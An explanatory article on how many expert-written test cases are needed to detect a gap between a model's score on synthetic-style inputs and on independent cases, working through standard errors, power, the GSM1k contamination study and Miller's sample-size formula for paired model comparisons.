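# How many expert-written test cases are needed to detect a generalisation gap, and what they cost

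## What the test compares, and what statistical power means

A generalisation gap is the difference between a machine-learning model's score on material like its training data and its score on material from elsewhere. The gap matters more now that developers train models on text generated for that purpose by a large language model. Generated text is cheap, comes with labels, and exposes no confidential records. But to learn whether a model trained on it can do real work, the model has to be tested on cases that people wrote without the generator, and in law or medicine the people who can write them are expensive. These test sets therefore tend to hold tens of cases, or a few hundred. Before paying for any cases, a developer can use statistics to work out how large a gap a set of that size can reveal.

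In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, for example, Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that sorts proposed changes to a contract clause into acceptable and unacceptable. Their industrial partner, a utility company, could supply only 430 labelled revisions, so they had a Llama model write more and kept about 27,000 of those. They trained the classifier only on generated revisions, then tested it on held-out generated revisions and on the real ones. Their simplest version classified 84.4% of the generated revisions and 79.3% of the real ones correctly. For their best version, the figures were 85.9% and 84.7%.

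The held-out generated revisions are *synthetic-style inputs*, meaning test inputs made by the same generator as the training data, or in the same way. The real revisions are *independent cases*, meaning people produced them without using the generator or its outputs. The *gap* is the score on synthetic-style inputs minus the score on independent cases, in percentage points. It was 5.1 points for the simplest classifier and 1.2 for the best. Both figures probably understate the gap, because the test cases influenced the training data. The researchers showed the generator real examples and discarded any generated revision whose label disagreed with most of its nearest real neighbours.

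Measuring a generalisation gap requires a score on held-out cases of the kind used in training and a score on the expert-written cases. In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) planted one-sided terms, such as uncapped liability for one party, in sound clauses from Japanese government model contracts, then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on reviews of the altered clauses. On 93 held-out clauses from a lawyer-supervised drafting committee, the trained model covered 24.2% of the points on a checklist drawn from the official commentary, and the base model covered 24.0%. Shin concludes that skill at spotting planted problems did not transfer. That may be right, but without a score on held-out planted problems, we can't tell whether the model learned the skill but failed to transfer it, or never learned it.

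### What a synthetic test score leaves open

More often, developers report only the score on synthetic-style test cases and omit the score on expert-written ones. Suppose the generator nearly always uses the phrase "in its sole discretion" when asked for an unacceptable revision. A classifier that has learned to detect only that phrase will score well on held-out generated revisions, and testing it on ten thousand more will not lower its score. But the classifier will miss a revision in which the opposing lawyer shifts the same power to her client by rewriting a definition.

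Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, formalise this worry as a theorem. They assume that the same rule determines the correct label everywhere, and that some real inputs lie in a region the generator never reaches. A classifier could then agree with the best possible one wherever the generator reaches and contradict it everywhere else. The two would make identical errors on synthetic data, so no amount of that data could distinguish them. If the model family is flexible enough to approximate the second classifier, a model can score almost perfectly on synthetic data and still fail on almost all the uncovered cases.

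They also built such a classifier. Four image generators recreated photographs of big cats and bears, and the researchers trained a network on correct labels for the generated images and inverted labels for the real ones. It misclassified at most 0.5% of synthetic images but 99.25% of real photographs. They acknowledge that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce that network. When they trained 90 different architectures normally, synthetic and real error moved together, with an r² (the share of variation in one that the other accounts for) of up to 0.92 within a single generator. So a synthetic score can help to pick the better of two models, at least for images. It is much less useful for estimating the size of the gap, because the correlation would be perfect even if every model lost exactly twenty points on real photographs. Odunlami and colleagues still call synthetic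 test error "an unreliable proxy for real performance", and that seems the right reading of their evidence for a tester who wants to know how far a score will fall.

Work on text relies heavily on synthetic test data, which is an unreliable proxy for real text. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) present thirteen case studies in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, and only one reports its main score on messages written by patients. In another, a triage model reached 99.7% accuracy on generated messages and caught every emergency. It is not known whether the model would catch an emergency in a frightened patient's misspelt message. Apartsin and Aperstein write that a model can do worse on real text "in ways that held-out synthetic evaluation cannot detect".

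### Standard error, significance and power

Suppose, then, that a developer does pay for independent cases. Lawyers write 50 clauses and the model judges 40 of them correctly, a score of 80%. Another 50 clauses from the same lawyers would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the cases in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible cases. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the score on one such draw and the score the model would get on the whole population. For answers that are simply right or wrong,

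$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where *s* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of cases. With *s* = 0.8 and *n* = 50 this comes to √(0.16/50), or about 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the lawyers' 50 clauses place the model somewhere between 69% and 91%. The formula assumes that the cases are unrelated to each other. Fifty clauses from five contracts would pin the score down less well.

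The standard error of the gap combines the uncertainty of both scores. Synthetic-style inputs cost almost nothing, so a tester can run thousands of them and reduce the uncertainty in that score to less than one percentage point. The calculations below treat that uncertainty as zero. If the two test sets are similar in size, each needs more cases than these calculations suggest.

Chance alone will produce some difference between the two scores, so the tester needs a rule for when to treat a difference as a real gap. The *significance level* is the probability of declaring a gap when the true gap is zero. By convention it is 5%, two-sided, so the 5% covers false alarms in both directions, since a model can also do better on the independent cases. An observed gap is then significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 11.1 points with 50 cases and a score near 80%.

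*Power* is the probability that a test detects a gap of a stated size if the gap exists. If the model scores 90% on synthetic-style inputs and would score 80% on the whole population of lawyers' clauses, the true gap is ten points. The threshold is 11.1 points, so the test detects the gap only when chance pushes the measured gap past the threshold, which happens about 42% of the time. After paying for 50 expert cases, the developer is still more likely than not to miss a model that makes twice as many mistakes as its synthetic score implied. If the synthetic score is 85% and the true gap is five points, the power is about 14%.

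The same calculation also runs backwards. The *minimum detectable gap* is the smallest true gap that a given design detects with stated power, usually 80%. Miller derives the corresponding quantity for the difference between two models, and the reasoning carries over. A true gap that sits exactly on the significance threshold gets over it in half of all tests, because chance pushes the observed value up as often as down. To get over it in 80% of tests, the true gap must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

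$$\text{minimum detectable gap} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

For 50 cases at 80%, this gives a detectable gap of 15.8 points. The gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. It falls to 7.9 points with 200 cases and 4.0 with 800.

For the contract classifier, which scored 79.3% on 430 real revisions, the rule gives a standard error of just under two points and a minimum detectable gap of about 5.5 points. The observed gap of 5.1 points is 2.6 standard errors, which is significant. (An observed gap can be smaller than the minimum detectable gap and still be significant, because it only has to exceed 1.96 standard errors.) The best classifier's gap of 1.2 points is about 0.7 standard errors, which a model with no true gap could easily have produced. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because most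 of the revisions came from just 20 contracts.

A result like the 1.2 points does not show that the gap is gone, because the test may have been too small to detect it. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a benchmark for drift in what language models store in persistent memory, compares its null result with the smallest effect it could detect. With 172 paired measurements, the 2.8 rule put that effect at about 0.033 on the benchmark's scale, and the observed effect was 0.009. Detecting an effect that small would take ten to fifteen times as many measurements, so the null result fits an effect too small to detect at least as well as it fits no effect. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test set for tools that catch invented citations, has the same problem. For six of nine types of fake, statistical tests found no difference between generated and real fakes in title length, author count or year. But with only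 about 5 to 20 real entries per type, the tests had little chance of finding one, so *HALLMARK* does not claim that the two kinds are equivalent.

### Choosing the gap before writing the test

All of these calculations depend on how large a gap is worth detecting, which statistics cannot determine. Medical researchers face the same question when they plan a randomised trial. The *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* recommends setting the difference in advance, at a size that at least one key stakeholder group considers realistic or important.

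A realistic gap is not always an important one. A gap of 1.2 points is realistic, since the contract classifier showed one, but detecting it with 80% power would take about 7,000 independent cases, and it is hard to think of a decision in a contracts office that it would change. Importance to the decision at stake is therefore the better guide.

A legal department might receive 1,000 revised clauses a month and want a classifier to sort them, so that a lawyer reads only the ones it flags. The classifier scores 95% on synthetic-style inputs, so the department expects 50 mistakes a month. Its lawyers think they could repair somewhat more than that, but not 100. The plan would fail if the true score were 90%, so the test must be able to detect a five-point gap. If the lawyers could accept 150 mistakes, the test would only need to detect a ten-point gap and could be much smaller.

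How much a five-point fall matters depends on the starting score. The fall from 95% to 90% doubles the mistakes, while a fall from 60% to 55% raises them by an eighth, from 400 to 450 a month, and a sensible department would already have been supervising a classifier of that quality. Anyone who sets a meaningful gap should write down the two error rates next to the difference in points. The number of cases needed to detect a gap also changes along the scale, because *s*(1 − *s*) is largest at 50%. By the 2.8 rule, detecting the more serious fall, to a true score of 90%, takes about 280 independent cases, while detecting the fall to 55% takes about 780.

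The size of gap that counts as meaningful depends on the department's decision, not on what a test within its budget can detect. Fifty cases can detect a gap of about 16 points. If the department would abandon its plan at a gap of five points, a fifty-case test could find no gap and still not settle whether to go ahead.

That is the reason to calculate the sample size before hiring anyone. Miller suggests that people writing new tests use the sample-size formula to decide how many questions to commission. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first running a small pilot to estimate how much scores vary, then adding some margin. The calculation changed the design of *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment. Its part on one-sided refusals began with 30 pairs of prompts. The power analysis showed that 30 pairs could reveal only flagrant bias,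 so the designers raised the number to 50, though they say that even 50 will detect only strong asymmetries. For any subset with fewer than 25 pairs, their analysis software prints "insufficient sample" and an interval, with no significance test.

Even a large, statistically significant gap does not prove that the model failed to generalise. The specialists may have written harder cases than the generator did. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) found that model-written test items were often valid but easier for models to solve than human-written ones. The answer key may also be wrong, so that the model loses points for correct answers. The contract study may have this problem, because its researchers inferred most of their labels from tracked edits, marking a clause unacceptable whenever a negotiator had edited it.

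## GSM1k: 1,205 new problems to detect a gap of a few points

GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By April 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, but the problems had been online for years, so the models might have trained on them or on close imitations. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI, a company that supplies human-labelled data, compared scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a new set they paid people to write to the same pattern. They made a thorough attempt to rule out harder problems and wrong answer keys as causes of a gap.

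People wrote both GSM8K and GSM1k, so neither set is synthetic. GSM8K stands in for synthetic-style inputs because it resembles what the models may have learned from, and GSM1k provides the independent cases. Newer models have long since replaced those in the study, but its statistics still apply, and its appendix lists every model's score on both sets.

### From 2,108 drafts to 1,205 problems

Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new one with the same number of steps. The instructions banned chatbots. A trusted reviewer checked the draft, and then a different annotator solved it without seeing the intended answer. If the two answers differed, Scale AI discarded the problem. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed the independent solve and 1,375 passed a final audit. The new problems still tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's. Because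 arithmetic with large numbers is harder for language models, the researchers discarded problems until the answer sizes matched as closely as possible, which left 1,205.

About 43% of the drafts did not reach the test, and three quarters of those were lost at or before the independent solve. At that rate, a developer who needs 400 accepted cases must commission about 700. Scale AI paid its annotators $20 to $25 an hour and about $180,000 in total, including the experiments on difficulty described below. That is roughly $85 per draft and $149 per accepted problem, for grade-school arithmetic. According to Scale AI's *Math*, a web page about the benchmark, 44 annotators did the work in three weeks.

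Discarding problems on which two people disagree helps keep wrong answers out of the answer key, but it probably also makes the test easier. People make more mistakes on hard problems, and a mistake by the second solver causes a valid problem to be discarded. A developer who filters expert-written cases this way but doesn't filter the synthetic-style inputs will tend to underestimate the gap.

### Checking that the two sets are equally hard

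Matching step counts is a rough way to match difficulty. The researchers estimated the number of steps by counting the calculations marked in each GSM8K solution. They acknowledge that a problem with more steps isn't necessarily harder, so they ran three checks on the finished set.

Nineteen crowdworkers tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in groups of five (the other four were from GSM8K), and were rewarded for finding it. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts; guessing would give 20%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the result is compatible with guessing. Even if people can't tell the two sets apart, the sets may differ in difficulty.

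For a more direct check, 14 crowdworkers solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GSM1k was comparable and perhaps slightly easier, so difficulty was unlikely to explain a substantial drop in a model's score. But with only 14 workers, the check could miss a small difference in difficulty. If the standard deviations describe the spread between workers, and the two rounds count as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.39 problems. By the 2.8 rule, the check could reliably detect a difference of about 1.1 problems, or a quarter of the average worker's total. A difference in difficulty that lowers a model's score by three or four points could easily be smaller than that.

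Finally, the researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training predates GSM8K, and found minimal differences between their scores on the two sets. The largest GPT-2 model scored 0.9% on GSM8K and 0.7% on GSM1k, but a model that fails nearly every problem would score about the same even if GSM1k were harder.

The stronger models' higher scores on GSM1k are another sign that it was slightly easier, though much of the difference seems to come from the marking. Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2% on GSM8K and 82.4% on GSM1k, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 79.7% and 83.5%. The software took the last number in each response as the answer, and it could reject "24.0" when the answer key had 24. When people extracted the answers from eleven models instead, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.5% on GSM8K and 95.2% on GSM1k, and eight of the eleven did slightly worse on GSM1k. If GSM1k is easier, the measured drops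 understate how much the models lose on new problems, and the reverse holds if it is harder. The evidence can't establish the difference in difficulty to within a point or two.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, proposes a cheaper and more sensitive check: train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their text alone. The matching worked if the classifier does no better than chance; otherwise, the features it relies on show where the sets differ. In a test of synthetic training, those features would be the useful result, since a classifier could probably always tell generated cases from expert ones.

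An unmatched feature can account for much of an apparent gap. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and reported that leading models did worse on the variants. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the 25 models, using a statistical model that allows each question its own difficulty, and found a significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, half of those eight changes were no longer significant. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in GSM1k by matching the size of the answers, but they did not match the size of the numbers in the questions.

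### How many cases two separate sets need

Zhang and colleagues could not treat the score on GSM8K as exact, because its test set has only 1,319 questions, as *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) notes. Both scores then carry sampling error. If the cases in the two sets are unrelated, the variance of the gap (the square of its standard error) is the sum of the variances of the two scores:

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{N_s} + \frac{p_e(1-p_e)}{n_e}$$

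Here *p*ₛ is the score on *N*ₛ synthetic-style inputs and *p*ₑ the score on *n*ₑ independent cases. By the 2.8 rule, a test for a true gap *g* can allow a variance of at most (*g*/2.8)². Solving for the number of independent cases gives

$$n_e = \frac{p_e(1-p_e)}{(g/2.8)^2 - p_s(1-p_s)/N_s}$$

For a model that scores 90% on synthetic-style inputs, the formula gives these approximate numbers of independent cases:

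| True gap | Score on independent cases | Synthetic score known exactly | 10,000 synthetic-style inputs | 1,000 synthetic-style inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 70% | 41 | 41 | 42 |
| 10 points | 80% | 126 | 126 | 135 |
| 5 points | 85% | 400 | 412 | 558 |

With 1,000 synthetic-style inputs, the sampling error in the synthetic score has little effect on the number of expert cases needed to detect a large gap, but it raises that number by 40% for a five-point gap. Detecting a smaller gap requires a lower total variance. For a 20-point gap, the total can be at most 0.0051, and the synthetic score contributes 0.00009, or less than 2% of that limit. For a five-point gap, the limit is 0.00032, so the same 0.00009 is 28% of it, and more expert cases are needed to keep the total within the limit. At a gap of about 2.7 points, the synthetic score's variance alone reaches the limit, and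 no number of expert cases would be enough.

With 10,000 synthetic-style inputs instead of 1,000, the test for a five-point gap needs 146 fewer expert cases. At GSM1k's price per accepted problem, those 146 cases would cost about $22,000.

Scale AI could not use this remedy, because nobody could add to the GSM8K test set. For a model that scores 80% on both sets, the standard error of the gap is √(0.16/1319 + 0.16/1205), or 1.6 points, and the minimum detectable gap is about 4.5 points. It would have been 3.2 points if the GSM8K score had been exact. Even an unlimited supply of new problems would have lowered it only to 3.1 points. The minimum detectable gap also varies with the model's score, from 5.6 points for a model near 50% to 3.3 for one near 90%. With $180,000 and 1,205 accepted problems, the study could reliably detect a gap of four or five points in a typical model, but would often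 miss a gap of two or three.

### The drops, model by model

The appendix lists 63 models. The largest drop was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which fell from 43.7% to 35.7%. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B with extra training in mathematics, fell from 82.6% to 75.4%. (An earlier version of the study, with 1,250 problems, reported drops of up to 13 points.)

Seventeen of the 63 models show drops of more than 1.96 standard errors. The study reports p-values below 0.05 for 22 models, but these match a one-tailed test, not the two-tailed test described in the table. If no model had a true gap, chance would produce one or two drops this large on average, so 17 is good evidence that some of them are real, though it doesn't identify which.

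A tester needs a stricter threshold to conclude that a particular model has a gap. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold to about 3.4 standard errors. Only Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd and Llama 3 8B Instruct exceed it. The correction matters in smaller studies too. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of constructive proofs, compared 12 models on original and reworded problems and found a deviation of 4.0 ± 3.6 points for one of them, which was significant before the correction but not after it.

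The choice of prompt can also change the gap by several points. The standard prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. When Zhang and colleagues used worked examples from elsewhere, with a different answer format, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and a Phi-3 Medium model went from a drop of 4.4 to a gain of 0.5. A DeepSeek mathematics model went from a gain of 3.1 points to a drop of 6.4. Its GSM8K score also rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, which suggests that its score under the standard prompt mostly reflected whether it wrote its answers in the expected format. Standard errors computed from the number of cases don't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompt. A developer should therefore choose the prompt before seeing either score, or report the gap under several prompts.

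The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost between 0.2 and 0.6 points, and GPT-4 and the larger Claude 3 models gained slightly. GPT-4o's 95% interval runs from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 2.2, so the test rules out a large drop but not one of a point or two. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations: the developers may have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems regardless of what they saw in training. They lean towards the second, because Mistral Large showed no drop while Mistral's smaller models did, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

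### Ten models from one developer

Zhang and colleagues singled out the Mistral and Phi families as systematically overfit to GSM8K. Of ten models that Mistral released, nine did worse on GSM1k, by 0.9 to 3.5 points, and Mistral Large was level. Each drop has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so only Mistral Medium's is significant by itself. But sampling error should push some scores up and others down, and nearly all of these went down. The average drop is 2.3 points. If the ten results were independent, its standard error would be 1.7/√10, or about 0.5 points, so a family-wide gap too small to detect in one model could be detected across all ten.

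The results are not independent, because all ten models answered the same problems. If the annotators happened to write a few more awkward problems than usual, every model would suffer together, and testing an eleventh would not reveal it. If *ρ* is the correlation between the sampling errors in any two models' gaps, the standard error of the average is

$$1.7 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 9\rho}{10}}$$

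With *ρ* at 0.5, this comes to about 1.3 points, and an average drop of 2.3 points is no longer significant, though it still is with *ρ* at 0.3. The correlation can't be calculated from total scores, so the Mistral pattern is only suggestive. The Phi result depends less on this reasoning because all six Phi models scored lower, by 1.1 to 6.3 points, and four of the drops are individually significant.

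Comparing models from different families helps to distinguish overfitting in one family from a new set of problems that happens to be harder. Harder problems should lower every model's score, but GPT-3.5 Turbo fell only from 76.0% to 75.0% and DBRX Instruct from 73.0% to 72.6%, while Mistral Medium fell from 79.0% to 75.5%. Comparing two models' gaps on the same two sets removes any difference in difficulty that affects both models equally.

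That comparison works best between models with similar scores. All 16 models that scored between 40% and 70% on GSM8K did worse on GSM1k, regardless of who made them. Overfitting may have been common among models of that strength, or GSM1k may have been slightly harder in a way that barely affects strong models. If the new problems lowered every model's odds of a correct answer by the same proportion, a change that lowered a 50% score by four points would lower a 93% score by only about one point. The leading models' nearly unchanged scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the two sets were equally hard.

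### What caused the drops

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised GSM8K by measuring the probability each one assigned to the text of its test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had the second-largest drop, yet it assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data on solution steps to train a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this process passed on GSM8K's chains of reasoning even if the problems themselves never appeared in the data. This is only one model and the explanation is a guess, but the case suggests that training on synthetic data can create a gap without any leaked test questions. The developers of the Llemma models had found a few GSM8K problems in the training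 data, yet those models showed minimal overfitting.

Later work partly supports the idea of a leak. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination test to four small open models released after most of those in the GSM1k study. The test flagged 21% to 78% of GSM8K questions, depending on the model, but none in a version that kept the wording and numbers and redefined the arithmetic operators. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K questions and counted logical errors. Mistral 7B's error rate rose by four points and GPT-4o's by about one, in line with the GSM1k results. Phi-3 Mini's fell by two, which is hard to explain if the Phi models had memorised the questions.

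Braun argues that the scores alone can't show why a model does worse on GSM1k. The model may have memorised GSM8K problems, but the drop could equally come from imperfect matching between the two sets, or from a model that has adapted to GSM8K's format without memorising any of its problems. For new benchmarks, Braun recommends keeping a random share of the questions private before release, which gives the public and private parts the same expected difficulty without any matching. Splitting the questions makes each part smaller, so a gap is harder to detect. Two random halves of GSM8K's 1,319 questions would have a minimum detectable gap of about 6.2 points at 80% accuracy. A developer testing a model trained on synthetic data can't use this method, because a generator wrote one set and specialists wrote the other. That developer has to match the difficulty by hand, as Scale AI did, and put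 more effort into the check that 14 crowdworkers carried out.

GSM1k was useful only briefly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96.6% on it in 2024, which left little room for a gap, and Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025. The company had kept the problems private but promised to publish them by the end of 2025. Its *gsm1k* repository on the data-sharing site Hugging Face now includes a test set, so models trained since that set's release may have seen the new problems too.

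## Miller's sample-size formula: two models on the same cases

In the GSM1k study, each model answered two different sets of problems, and luck in the choice of problems affected both scores. A developer may also want to know whether a model trained on synthetic data does better on expert-written cases than the model it would replace. Here both models can answer the same cases, so much of that luck cancels out. Miller, at Anthropic, derived a formula for the number of cases this comparison needs in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

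The comparison also measures the difference in gaps, which is one model's gap minus the other's. Suppose the old model scores 90% on synthetic-style inputs and 80% on lawyers' clauses, and the new one scores 95% and 80%. Their gaps are 10 and 15 points, so the difference is five points. Synthetic-style inputs are cheap enough to use in large numbers, which makes the 90% and 95% almost exact. Nearly all the uncertainty in the five points therefore comes from comparing the two models on the lawyers' clauses.

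### Case variance and run-to-run variance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can judge a clause correctly once and wrongly the next time. Miller therefore splits the variance of a score into two parts. *Case variance* arises because some cases are harder than others. *Run-to-run variance* is the variation in one model's score on the same case when it answers again. If *x* is the model's long-run success rate on a case and *σ*² is the variance of a single answer's score around that rate, then

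$$\text{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + E[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

where *E* means the average over cases. Adding cases reduces both parts. If the model answers each case *K* times and the tester averages the results, only the run-to-run part shrinks, to *E*[*σ*²]/*K*. Ten answers to a hard clause measure precisely how hard that clause is, but they give no information about the clauses the lawyers didn't write.

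In Miller's worked example, the model's success rates on different cases are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The case variance is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. They add up to 1/4, which is *s*(1 − *s*) for a score of 50%. With *K* answers per case, the total is 1/12 + 1/(6*K*), so repeated answers multiply the variance by

$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

Two answers per case cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. With 50 cases, the minimum detectable gap falls from 19.8 points with one answer per case to 14.0 with four, and it can't fall below 11.4. Four answers to each of 50 cases give the same minimum detectable gap as one answer to each of 100. Another 50 cases would cost about $7,500 at GSM1k's price, while 150 more answers from a model usually cost far less.

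Real cases are rarely spread so evenly, and repeated answers help less when most of the variance lies between cases. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, estimated both parts of the variance with data from 22 models for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's web summary of the work, *New Report*, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. In one, the models solve word problems about small tables, and in the other they judge whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each argument, but their performance varied more between table problems than between arguments. Repeated answers would therefore help more with the arguments, which the average scores don't show.

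Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Given a fixed number of model calls, Messing therefore used new questions first and varied the prompt wording once those ran out, which roughly halved the error. A tester with 60 expert-written cases runs out of new cases almost at once, so it makes sense to spread the repeated answers over several reasonable prompts.

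Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models at Meta on many tests, mostly of mathematics and programming. A model's success rates on individual questions tended to follow a U-shaped curve, with the model nearly always solving some questions, nearly always failing others, and fewer falling in between. On the curve that Wang fitted, half of the variance in a single model's score comes from differences between questions and half from variation between answers to the same question, so repeated answers can at most halve the number of cases needed. Detecting a ten-point gap when the model scores 80% on independent cases takes about 126 cases with one answer each, or about 70 with ten answers each.

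However, ten answers to each of 50 cases should not be treated as 500 separate cases. In the example with evenly spread success rates, a tester who did so would report a standard error of 2.2 points when the true figure is 4.5. The correct method is to average the answers to each case, then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, to remove run-to-run randomness. Suppose the model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to get each question right or wrong. The run-to-run variance disappears, but the case variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one answer at the normal setting, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Wang saw much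 the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run-to-run variance was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 and case variance at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In another of Miller's examples, the score rises from 67% to 75%, so a developer who measured the gap at temperature zero would learn little about the model at its normal setting. If the model answers in a single word, a better way to remove run-to-run variance is to use the probability it assigns to the correct word as its score.

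### Why the same cases make a comparison more precise

If lawyers happen to write an unusually hard batch of clauses, both models score lower, but the difference between them may hardly change. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this. The tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each case, then calculates the standard error from those differences. For models A and B, the variance of the difference on one case is

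$$\text{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)$$

The covariance in the last term is positive if the models tend to score low on the same cases, and the stronger this tendency, the more variance the term removes. Run-to-run variance doesn't cancel, because one model's random errors are independent of the other's.

Repeated answers are more valuable in a paired comparison than in a test of one model, because pairing removes much of the case variance, so run-to-run variance makes up more of what remains. Wang compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that run-to-run variance was usually the larger part of the remaining variance. Messing's result for MMLU is compatible with this, because it concerns one model's score at a time.

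HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 questions. Wang calculated that, for models that score about 50%, two scores must differ by 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over many answers together reduce it to between 2 and 4. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times the significance threshold, or roughly 15 points with neither method and 3 to 6 with both.

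The benefit is even larger when the two models are closely related, such as a model trained on synthetic data and its base model. In one example, Wang used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging over five successive versions from each run raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

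Averaging changes what the test measures. Wang gives the example of one model that is right 60% of the time on every question and another that is right 90% of the time. Their averaged scores differ by 30 points, but a user who asked each model many times and took the most common answer would get nearly every question right with either. Averaging is therefore appropriate only if the tester cares about the model's typical single answer.

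Wang's rule of thumb for planning is that, with one answer per case, the variance of the paired difference between two similar models is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their score. This is also the variance of a single model's score. So if the synthetic scores are nearly exact, a set of expert-written cases can measure the difference between two models' gaps about as precisely as it measures one model's gap. Without pairing, the same precision would take twice as many cases. Wang's data come from tests with objectively correct answers, so a tester whose cases require legal or medical judgement should check the rule on a pilot.

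Comparing two models on the same cases can't make the estimate of one model's gap more precise. That would require matched cases, with two versions of each case, as in the health benchmark JHealthBench-L.

### The sample-size formula

Miller combines repeated answers and pairing in one formula for the number of cases:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

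- *n* is the number of unrelated cases. (Miller gives another version for related cases.)
- *δ* is the true difference between the two models' scores that the test should detect.
- *α* is the significance level, and *z*_{α/2} is 1.96 for a two-sided level of 5%.
- *β* is the probability of missing a difference of size *δ*, so power is 1 − *β*, and *z*_β is 0.84 for 80% power.
- *ω*² is the case variance that remains after pairing, which is Var(*x*_A) + Var(*x*_B) − 2Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B).
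- *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are the average run-to-run variances of the two models.
- *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per case.

In Miller's first example, the models have no run-to-run variance, *ω*² is 1/9, and the tester wants to detect a difference of three percentage points. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 questions.

His second example has a fixed set of 198 questions and a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each model. Solving the formula for *δ* gives a minimum detectable difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten (Miller rounds both down). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that neither the model nor the questions became more accurate.

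With 60 cases instead of 198, the minimum detectable difference is about 24 points with one answer per case, 15 with five and 14 with ten. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 12. The tester would need about 185 cases to reach 14 points with one answer per case. Using ten answers per case therefore avoids the need for 125 more cases, which would cost about $18,600 at GSM1k's price.

Miller's formula is correct, but the value used for *ω*² contains a small mistake. Miller derives 1/9 from two scores that each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, but those assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12, or 1/12. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. With 1/12, the first example needs 727 questions instead of 969, and 60 cases can detect differences of about 23 and 12 points instead of 24 and 14.

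The examples also assume a lot of run-to-run variance. With one answer per case, the total variance in Miller's second example is 4/9, or 0.44, while Wang's rule gives 0.25 for models that score 50% and 0.16 for models that score 80%. Under Wang's rule, 60 cases with one answer each can detect a difference of about 18 points at a score of 50%, or about 14 points at 80%.

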